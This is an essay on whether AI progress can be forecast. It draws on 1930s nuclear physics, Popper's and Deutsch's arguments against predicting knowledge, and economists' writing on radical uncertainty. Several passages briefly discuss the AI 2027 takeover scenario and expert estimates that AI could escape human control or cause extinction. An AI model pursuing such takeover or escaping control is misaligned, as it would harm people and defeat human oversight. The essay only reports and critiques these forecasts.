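# Forecasting AI when discoveries cannot be foreseen: bounded extrapolation and radical uncertainty

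## The question and the terms it needs

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines will be able to do and when. The AI systems of the 2030s will depend partly on methods that nobody has discovered yet, and a forecaster cannot describe a method before someone discovers it. Some philosophers conclude that such forecasts are impossible in principle. Many AI researchers answer that computing power and algorithms have improved fairly steadily, and that these trends limit what AI can become even though the discoveries behind them are unknown. The dispute is older than AI, and nuclear physics in the 1930s is a well-documented case.

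### Rutherford and Szilard

In 1932 James Chadwick identified the neutron, a nuclear particle without electric charge, and John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton split lithium nuclei with protons from a particle accelerator. Newspapers wrote of boundless energy. But on 11 September 1933 their colleague Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and led the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to the next day's Times, as reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011).

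He based this view on a calculation. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986), a history of how scientists received the discovery, gives the figures from a 1936 lecture. Each split lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron-volts (MeV, a unit of energy for single particles), but only one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, and the accelerator had to supply energy to all of them. With 1 MeV protons, the experimenter would put in 100 million MeV to get 17 MeV out, nearly six million times as much energy as the process released.

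How much Rutherford claimed depends on the version of the speech. Badash and colleagues quote him as dismissing atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, omits the qualification and describes such expectations as "the merest moonshine". In another version, he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. A conditional forecast states what will happen if certain conditions hold. Rutherford's was sound as a conditional forecast about accelerators, but wrong as a statement about what would happen whatever physicists found, as evidence showed less than ten years later.

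It is also uncertain whether Rutherford believed the stronger claim. The historian John Jenkin, as summarised by Backreaction, thinks Rutherford suspected that neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played this down because he feared a new weapon. Around 1930, Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence, but Badash and colleagues are unsure whether this was more than idle talk.

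Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper, and it bothered him. As he later told the story, he was crossing Southampton Row at a traffic light when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two would split two more nuclei and free four neutrons, and a large enough lump of the element would sustain the reaction without an accelerator. Popular accounts date this to 12 September, but Szilard gave the month as October in another recollection, quoted by Atomic Archive.

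He did not know which element would do it. His first candidate was beryllium, which is stable, because a wrong published value for the mass of helium had misled him. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied on heavier forms of the neutron for which he had no good evidence. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had exposed to neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 MeV. Frisch named the process fission. On 2 December 1942 the first reactor, in Chicago, sustained a chain reaction.

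### Five objects of a forecast

People who argue about whether discoveries are predictable are often talking about predicting different things. The nuclear case includes five of these, and a forecaster can be right about one while knowing nothing about another.

The content of a discovery is what somebody finds out, in this case that a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron breaks into two large pieces. No physicist forecast this in 1933, but Szilard and the Soviet theorist Lev Landau made conditional forecasts that proved correct. Szilard, who came nearest, could say what the element must do but not which element did it or how. When someone asked Landau in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that the problem would be solved if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases further neutrons.

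Predicting the date is a separate matter, and the record of such predictions is poor. Badash and colleagues cite the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky, who wrote in 1922 that atomic energy would inevitably come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the Moon, but it came more than a quarter of a century earlier. The best date came from a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, which put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, within months of the real event. He had no method that would explain the success, so it was probably luck.

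A forecaster can also ask how fast discoveries arrive without asking what they are. Between 1932 and 1934, physicists found the neutron and the positive electron, split nuclei by machine and made ordinary elements radioactive. Rutherford compared the period to his early years in Montreal, when there was something new every week. Anyone who expected that pace to last would have correctly predicted several more important results by 1940 without mentioning uranium.

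Inputs to research are the money, people and equipment that go into it, and laboratories plan these years ahead. Cockcroft and Walton's apparatus gave protons energies of 700 kilovolts, according to *Atomic Transmutation*, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already building a generator for ten million volts. Rising voltages were therefore safe to forecast, but that forecast would have been little help in predicting the route to nuclear power, since fission came out of neutron experiments and patient chemistry. The same report in Nature made a better forecast about tools when it said the neutron was certain to prove a powerful weapon of research.

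The last object is a limit that no discovery will exceed. Under Einstein's equation E = mc², for example, a nuclear reaction cannot release more energy than corresponds to the mass it loses. Physicists could apply this limit to reactions that nobody had yet produced. Francis Aston, who measured atomic masses, calculated in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. Such a limit does not show whether engineers will ever come near it. People also set limits too low. The physicist Robert Millikan argued that only the heavy radioactive elements would yield energy by breaking up, and that because they made up less than one percent of matter, mankind was powerless to do titanic damage. As Badash and colleagues point out, he ignored fusion, and one percent of the Earth's crust is a great deal of material.

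### The vocabulary of AI trends

Forecasts of AI mostly concern inputs, rates and limits. A present-day AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on examples and gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's errors. Training compute, one of these inputs, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. FLOPS usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOPS perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

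Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Researchers also find better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when a new method reaches last year's level with half the operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a developer used four times the compute with methods three times as efficient, for example, it would have twelve times the effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is an unusual quantity to forecast because it combines the effects of many discoveries without describing any of them.

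A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its compute. In the usual form, each doubling of an input cuts the remaining reducible error by the same fraction, for example 5 percent. Prediction error does not directly measure whether the model can write a contract or repair a program, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When scores get close to the maximum, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer measure progress. Sarma and colleagues report that the leading score on MMLU, a broad examination, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024, with human experts at about 90 percent.

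The time horizon is meant to leave more room for measuring progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only minutes. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second International AI Safety Report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

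METR's 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If it starts at one hour and keeps that pace, it reaches two hours after seven months, four after 14 and eight after 21. In general, the time to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ start). Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week takes 5.3 doublings, or about 37 months. With a doubling time of four months, it would take about 21 months.

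On an ordinary graph, the early values of such a series lie flat along the bottom and the last few run off the top. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line whose slope shows the pace, and a change of pace appears as a bend. But the scale also makes errors look small. On a chart that spans many factors of ten, a point slightly above the line may be two or three times the value the line predicts.

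A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope or a jump far off the trend line. According to Sarma and colleagues, the weakness of extrapolation is that it assumes continuity and cannot predict the breakthroughs or plateaus that would end it. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically.

### Kinds of not knowing

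Nuclear physics also shows that "uncertain" can mean several things. Sometimes the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. Nobody could predict whether a particular proton would split a lithium nucleus, but experimenters had counted enough collisions to estimate that about one in 100 million would, and they could use that figure in calculations.

In other cases the possible outcomes are clear but the odds are not. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells how Szilard took his chain reaction to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, what he thought. Fermi called it a remote possibility. When pressed for a number, he said 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. A chain reaction was either possible or not, but Fermi had no set of similar cases on which to base his 10 percent. Another physicist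 with the same data could have said 1 percent or 40 percent without making an identifiable error.

The hardest condition is one in which the actual outcome is missing from the forecaster's list. Badash and colleagues found no sign that physicists speculated about splitting heavy nuclei before 1938, even though physicists knew the mass data that showed it would release energy. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack did raise the possibility of splitting, but physicists paid no attention. A possibility is therefore unconceived relative to a particular forecaster, and someone else may already have thought of it. A careful forecaster in 1935 could still have ended a list of routes to atomic power with a catch-all, "something not on this list". That entry would have covered fission, but it would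 not have given anyone a reason to look at uranium.

The term radical uncertainty covers both of the harder conditions: the forecaster cannot list all the outcomes, or cannot give them well-founded probabilities.

### Four positions and two questions

Some thinkers, from the philosopher Karl Popper to the physicist David Deutsch, argue that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable in principle, because anyone who could describe a future discovery would already have made it. Since the future of AI depends on such discoveries, people who apply this argument to AI regard long-range forecasts of it as prophecy.

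Economists who follow Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes accept that people must act on some view of the future, but they don't think people can always justify assigning that view a probability. When nobody can list the possible outcomes or count similar cases, these economists prefer plans that work tolerably well under many different futures.

Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, would assign a probability to every possibility, including the catch-all. They argue that anyone who acts has weighed the possibilities somehow, and that stating the weights lets others check them. The test is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in ten of the events a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen.

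Bounded extrapolation extends measured trends to get a range or a limit, and explicitly allows for the possibility that the trend or the model fails. Its users claim that compute and efficiency have grown regularly enough to rule out some futures, or at least make them unlikely, but they do not claim to know what researchers will discover.

These camps disagree about what logic rules out and about how reliable trends are in practice. If Popper's argument applies only to the content of discoveries, it does not rule out forecasting their dates, rates, inputs and limits, or extrapolating a trend in effective compute. If it also applies to whatever depends on that content, extrapolating the trend is no better than guessing. The second question is empirical and concerns how well trends hold and how often they break. Even if logic permits extrapolation, the resulting forecasts could be useless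 if exponential trends tend to break soon after someone extends them.

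## The case that future knowledge is unpredictable in principle

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, was thinking mainly about historicism, rather than technology, when he argued that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Historicism was his name for theories that claim to foretell the course of society from laws or trends in its past, and his main example was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was briefly a Marxist as a teenager. He later saw Austrian Marxists accept the rise of fascism because they thought it was a necessary stage on the way to the end of capitalism.

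### Popper's five steps

Popper had most of the arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935. But as *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, recounts, he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to the 1957 edition he claimed an outright refutation, in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
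2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of social development that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism has an impossible aim, and it collapses.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, points out that only the first two steps of Popper's argument are premises and that each later step follows from the earlier ones. The first premise is hard to deny. Antibiotics, for example, changed history, and nobody could have taken them into account before they were discovered. Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to accept this premise.

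The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise. If that premise is true, forecasts are unreliable wherever new knowledge affects the outcome, which in AI is almost everywhere. Popper claimed no more than that, and he made an exception for conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a tax cut will do in given circumstances.

### Why nobody can describe a discovery in advance

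Popper's brief argument for the second premise is that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who predicts a discovery has to describe it. A vague description fits many possible discoveries, not only the one people will make. If the description is precise enough to identify that discovery, the forecaster already has the knowledge, and the discovery is no longer in the future. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

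In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines two people in the Old Stone Age discussing the future. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists mainly of a radically new concept, since working out the concept is most of the work of inventing it.

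The Stone Age forecaster could have correctly predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads, but not whether they would use wheels or better sledges. He could not have foreseen potter's wheels, watermills or clockwork either, because they all depend on the invention of the wheel. So the argument also casts doubt on forecasts of what follows from a discovery.

A forecaster might try to predict a discovery without understanding it, for instance by working out the shapes of the letters in a paper that a physicist will publish in ten years. Popperians reply that anyone who could work out those shapes could write them down today. Other physicists could then read the paper, and its effects would begin now instead of in ten years.

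Even knowing about one discovery in advance would not be enough to predict its effects. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, uses the example of nuclear power, which Rutherford dismissed in 1933, to make this point in an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*. In 1900 radioactivity was a recent discovery, and nobody knew it could be a source of useful energy. Someone who had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that it would replace much of the world's coal and oil by mid-century and keep carbon dioxide from building up in the atmosphere. The prediction would have failed because an environmental movement, which nobody in 1900 foresaw, turned people against nuclear energy. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas as knowledge too, and considers them just as unpredictable as physics.

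### Why a predictor cannot predict itself

Popper found the short argument convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. It assumes that a forecaster has to understand the ideas he predicts, and a determinist could object that understanding is unnecessary. On the determinist's view, scientists are physical systems, so an intelligence that knew the position and speed of every particle could compute what they will write, just as astronomers compute eclipses. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined such an intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, in 1814.

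Popper replied in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950) and at greater length in *The Open Universe* (1982). In the book, he credits the method of proof to a personal communication from Alan Turing around 1950, as Vaden Masrani notes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021).

In the version of the proof that Takács sets out in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the predictor knows every law of physics and can carry out any relevant calculation. But it is a physical machine and part of the world it has to predict. Writing out an answer also takes time, and the predictor must finish before the event.

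Now suppose the machine has to predict its own complete state one hour from now. Its answer must describe the present conditions and everything the machine will do during the hour, including writing this answer. Say that the machine needs ten minutes to describe the present conditions, and that an account of an hour's work takes an hour to write. It then finishes after 70 minutes, ten minutes too late to predict the state. A faster machine does more in the hour and has correspondingly more to describe, so extra speed does not help. Because the answer is complete only after the event, it is what Popper calls a retrodiction.

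The machine cannot predict what it will write, and its future findings are part of that, so it cannot predict them either. Popper applies this conclusion to human scientists as well as calculating machines.

A logical obstacle remains even if calculation takes no time. Takács traces Popper's version of it to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. The philosopher Victor Gijsbers gets a similar result from Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker reports.

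Takács illustrates the obstacle with two light bulbs, one red and one blue. A superintelligent machine must predict which bulb will light at noon by pressing the matching button at 11:59. The machine knows all the laws of its deterministic world and has unlimited computing power. But a simple circuit detects which button the machine presses and then lights the other bulb, so the machine cannot answer correctly even though it knows about the circuit. It could be right only if the circuit could not detect its prediction, which is why some philosophers think the obstacle is physical and not purely logical.

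A second machine can predict the first from outside as long as it does not influence the first. Once the first receives the prediction, its behaviour depends on what the second does, so the second would have to predict itself to predict the first. The two machines now form a single system, and the original proof applies to that system. In the 1957 preface, Popper extended this reasoning to "societies" of interacting predictors, however complex. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

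Scientists form a society of this kind, because they publish their results and read one another's. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it concerns. McDonough sees an example in Marx's published analysis of the weaknesses of capitalism. Capitalists could read it and correct those weaknesses, so Marx's own work helped make his predictions fail.

An observer who kept his forecasts secret would avoid the effect, but to predict what scientists will think of next, he would need a large part of everything they know, which is more than any human being could hold. He would also have to know that he would keep the forecasts secret, and that depends on what he will learn in the meantime. Popper's proof would apply even to a very capable AI if it belongs to the world whose knowledge it is trying to predict and people read what it writes, because it is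 then one more predictor in the society.

### Odds and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch writes that no good explanation can predict an outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", if new knowledge is going to affect the course of events significantly (quoted on noah's notes, a personal website). He therefore also rejects the approach of many forecasters today, who would agree that they cannot know what people will discover, and who give probabilities instead.

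One reason is that the forecaster may not have thought of the most important possibilities. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had already found the most important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries ever replacing them was "exceedingly remote". He expected future discoveries to lie in the sixth decimal place. Within about a decade physicists had the beginnings of both quantum theory and relativity. Deutsch's point is that Michelson could not have judged these theories unlikely, because he had not conceived of them. His low probability reflected only the physics of 1894, which was a poor guide to what would replace it.

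Deutsch accepts probabilities when they come from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they understand how such rocks move. He thinks there is no way to estimate the chance for an object from the Oort cloud, a distant reservoir of comets, or from elsewhere in the galaxy. He rejects on similar grounds the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

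New knowledge can also change the odds that a forecaster is trying to estimate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares technological discoveries to balls drawn from an urn. In his analogy, white balls are beneficial, but a black one would destroy civilisation, and people will eventually draw one if they keep going. Deutsch objects that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, helps people defend themselves against dangers they have not met yet. If he is right, the proportion of black balls depends on what people learn, so a forecaster cannot treat it as fixed.

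Deutsch therefore distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. A prophecy claims to know something that nobody can know yet. He gives an example of good reasoning from Jules Verne's novel *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written around 1870, when nobody knew whether there was land or only frozen sea at the South Pole. Verne argued that icebergs come from glaciers and that glaciers form on land. Since there were far more icebergs in the far south than in the far north, he concluded that there had to be a southern continent. No later invention could have made this conclusion false, because it was about whether a continent already existed.

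Predictions about the future must be conditional. Astronomers can predict where Mars will be in a thousand years, provided that nobody moves it. Deutsch regards this as a good prediction because human affairs would have to change enormously before anyone moved a planet, a claim that is itself an explanation. The same reasoning does not support a similar prediction about the Earth's atmosphere, because people are already altering it. The explanations behind such predictions are also conjectures and may turn out to be false.

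Deutsch holds himself to the same standard. When Walker mentioned a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* that seems to promise an end to ageing within a few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if he had given a number of years, he had been prophesying and should not have put it that way. He would defend only the claim that nothing in present biology suggests a law of physics that limits the human lifespan.

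His view also explains why forecasting could once have been easier. When knowledge hardly grew, people could expect their great-grandchildren to suffer from the same diseases they did, and they were right until their society collapsed. But the longer a society survives and keeps creating knowledge, the less its future resembles anything its members can describe.

### Laws and trends

A forecaster can extend a line on a graph without knowing what anyone will discover, so extrapolation seems to avoid this problem. Popper thought historicists made their central mistake here, by treating trends as if they were laws.

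Unlike a law of nature, which holds everywhere and at all times, a trend such as the growth of a population over several centuries describes one stretch of history and lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Popper observed that a trend which has persisted for thousands of years may change within a decade. Someone who knows the conditions can still make a conditional prediction that the trend will continue for as long as they do. The historicist leaves out the condition and makes an unconditional prophecy. Popper attributed this to a lack of imagination, writing that the historicist "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change".

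Masrani uses the distinction to explain why some very long forecasts succeed. Astronomers expect Halley's Comet back in 2061 and can predict that two of Uranus's moons, Desdemona and Cressida, will collide in about a million years, because the law of gravitation will still hold then. Climate scientists looking decades ahead also rely on physics, including the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which gives the amount of water vapour that air can hold at each temperature. Trends, by contrast, stop, which is why no parent whose child grows one foot in its first year and two feet in its second expects the child to be fifty feet tall at fifty.

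Masrani objects only to extending trends arbitrarily far, not to all extrapolation. He does not think that giving a range of estimates solves the problem. His example is a paper on longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most morally. The paper estimates how many people will ever live by multiplying a number of centuries by a number of lives per century. An earlier draft assumed at least 10¹⁵ future beings in expectation, while the revised draft has six scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵ lives. The paper presents this range as a way of expressing uncertainty, but Masrani thinks each scenario repeats the same mistake. On this view, a forecaster who draws a wide band around a trend line allows for the trend to run faster or slower, but still assumes that the same process will continue throughout the forecast period.

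### The argument applied to AI

Masrani was replying to Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Daniel had argued that predicting AI is harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of problem. He pointed out that climate forecasters also have to extend social trends, and that researchers can work out when a computer as powerful as a brain will become affordable if Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

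Masrani answers that the two kinds of forecast differ in kind, because climate forecasts use laws and AI forecasts have only trends. Moore's law is a trend despite its name. He also rejects the idea that each new language model must be a step towards superintelligence, which he calls a supposed law of inevitable technological progress. His examples of "completely nonsensical predictions" include the statement that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, will exist within fifty years.

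The argument is stronger for effective compute, which rises partly through better algorithms. Extrapolating this trend assumes that researchers will keep finding better algorithms at about the same pace. Nobody can describe those algorithms in advance, and no law of nature guarantees that they exist or that somebody will find them on schedule. A Popperian can accept that effective compute has grown steadily for more than a decade and still ask what would keep it growing. Predicting that researchers will keep making discoveries means predicting the growth of knowledge, which is impossible according to Popper's second premise. Even if the trend held, forecasters would still need to know what the extra compute would make possible, and that may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

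Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's philosophy, has made a series of videos criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. Supporters of Hall's critique consider forecasts like this impossible in principle, however sophisticated their statistics. They argue that a model fitted to past data cannot predict ideas that do not exist yet or problems that nobody has formulated. They also reject the common defence that the scenario may be wrong only about its dates. In their view, people who make this defence repeat the main error, because they still assume that the events will happen and treat only the timing as uncertain.

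People who accept Popper's argument disagree about how far it goes. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani discusses Javier Milei's election as president of Argentina and proposes waiting four years to see how his policies turn out. As Masrani reports it, Hall does not think anyone can have expectations about the results of such policies. Masrani disagrees, and he can appeal to Popper, who wanted reformers to compare their results with what they had expected.

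Deutsch has another reason to distrust AI forecasts, which is that they measure progress in AI rather than progress in AGI. According to the summary of Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk to a Cambridge audience, he holds that the two kinds of progress are different and describes AI, considered as a computer program, as the opposite of AGI. He also holds that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that there is no sign it is imminent.

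Deutsch bases this view on his theory that people are universal explainers, who choose their own problems and create explanations that were not contained in anything they had observed. His followers often give the example of Darwin, who did not derive the theory of evolution from beak measurements. Engineers, by contrast, build an AI system to do well at tasks the engineers have chosen. Deutsch's followers think AGI requires someone to discover how people create explanations, and that more computing power cannot replace that discovery. If they are right, benchmark scores and time horizons measure progress towards something other than AGI, and a forecaster could extend those trends correctly for ten years without learning anything about when AGI will arrive.

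This last claim is about how minds and programs work, and it does not follow from Popper's argument. The argument also gives no reason to think that AGI is far away. If AGI depends on one missing idea and new ideas are unpredictable, somebody could have that idea next month. Promising that AGI will not arrive this century is therefore as much a prophecy as promising it by 2030.

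## The case for doing without probabilities

Popper tried to prove that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Several economists reached a similar conclusion without such a proof. They asked what people base their probabilities on, and argued that people have no basis for them in many important decisions, including many about new technology.

### From Knight to Kay and King

The American economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them from records of similar cases. In one of his examples, a champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for one-off judgements, such as whether a new product will sell,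 for which nobody has such records.

He used the distinction to explain profit. Firms can insure against risks, and competition removes any gain from bearing them, so lasting profit goes to people who make good judgments about uncertainties that no insurer could price. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, takes up this idea in *Radical Uncertainty*, his summary of a 2020 book he wrote with the economist John Kay. He argues that uncertainty drives a market economy because entrepreneurs create products that did not exist before.

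Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, described people's knowledge of the future as "fluctuating, vague and uncertain". In his sense, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and how soon a new invention would become obsolete. He saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities in such cases. People still have to act, so they assume that the present will continue, that current prices sum up the future correctly, or that the majority knows best. A forecaster who extends a trend line makes the first of these assumptions. Keynes warned that views formed this way can change suddenly and violently.

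The English economist G. L. S. Shackle (1903–1992) objected both to the numbers and to the assumption that the list of outcomes is complete. Probabilities must add up to one over a complete list, but people have to imagine the outcomes of their actions, and they can always imagine another. Suppose an investor gives three outcomes 50, 30 and 20 percent, then thinks of a fourth and gives it 20 percent. She must then cut the first three to 40, 24 and 16, although she has learned nothing about them. Shackle proposed asking instead how surprised a person would be by each outcome. Several rival outcomes can be unsurprising at once, and adding a new one doesn't change the other ratings. He also noted that many decisions, such as Napoleon's to fight at Waterloo, destroy the circumstances that gave rise to them, so nobody can repeat them and count the results.

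By the 1970s most economists had dropped Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman wrote in 1976 that he did not believe it was valid, and that economists could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. In his 2016 newspaper article *Radical uncertainty*, Kay recalls learning this view as a young economist and teaching it to the next generation. Kay now argues that if someone had described a smartphone to Friedman in 1976, Friedman would not have understood the description, let alone been able to judge the probability that anyone would invent or buy one.

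In their book, Kay and King replace Knight's terms with "resolvable" and "radical" uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or can describe it with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is radical. Kay is less sceptical of probabilities than Keynes. He thinks forecasters might be able to give them for copper prices, but that questions about society in fifty years are too open-ended.

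One of their examples of misplaced trust in numbers is from the financial crisis, when the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank had seen market moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. A standard deviation measures how far results usually stray from the average. In his review of the book, Chivers (2020) calculates that under the usual bell curve, a move of only seven standard deviations should come about once in three billion years. The bank had calculated its probabilities correctly, but from a model that did not fit the market.

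### The Abbottabad meeting

Kay and King return several times to Barack Obama's decision in spring 2011 about whether to send Navy SEALs to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. After the intelligence failures over Iraq's supposed weapons, the US government expected analysts to express their confidence as probabilities. Kay writes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that the CIA team leader was 95 percent certain bin Laden was there. Most of the others said about 80 percent, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama summed up that it was "50-50" and that he could not base the decision on any greater certainty. He later said he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

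Kay and King think Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing, not that the probability was 0.5. They think he needed an answer to "What is going on here?" more than a number. A man the analysts suspected of being bin Laden's former courier had led them to the compound, but it might have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Obama also had to ask what would happen if the raid went wrong, as Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran had. One helicopter did crash at the compound, and a reserve helicopter helped carry the team out.

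The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think the numbers were useful but the president misread them. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares the situation to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If 40 percent of the marbles in one urn and 80 percent in the other are red, the chance of drawing red is 60 percent. Averaging four of the figures Obama heard (40, 60, 80 and 95) gives 69 percent, well above 50-50.

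Obama could also have given some advisers more weight than others. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said everyone had the same intelligence and their estimates differed because of past experience. Morell's own estimate was 60 percent, because the Iraq affair had made him cautious. The lowest figure came from a team whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount it. They suspect Obama leaned towards caution, or fell back on 50-50 as people often do when a question confuses them.

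Abbottabad is a weaker example than Kay and King's frequent use of it suggests. Bin Laden was either in the compound or not, so the list of possibilities was complete and Shackle's objection does not apply. But Friedman and Zeckhauser don't answer that objection. They say that "ignorance", which they define as nobody being able to state all the possible answers, is common in intelligence work, but they leave it outside the scope of their article.

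### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Both difficulties arise with AI, where the outcomes are hard to list and there is little to base the odds on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the second point about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind companies using such forecasts. They object to governments using them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster could try to justify a number in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail.

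The first is induction from similar cases, as when insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second is deduction from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Deutsch, accept odds for asteroid strikes, since astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to giant ones nobody has seen. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimate, and it doesn't bear on whether people would lose control of such a machine.

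That leaves personal judgement. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants tried for months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

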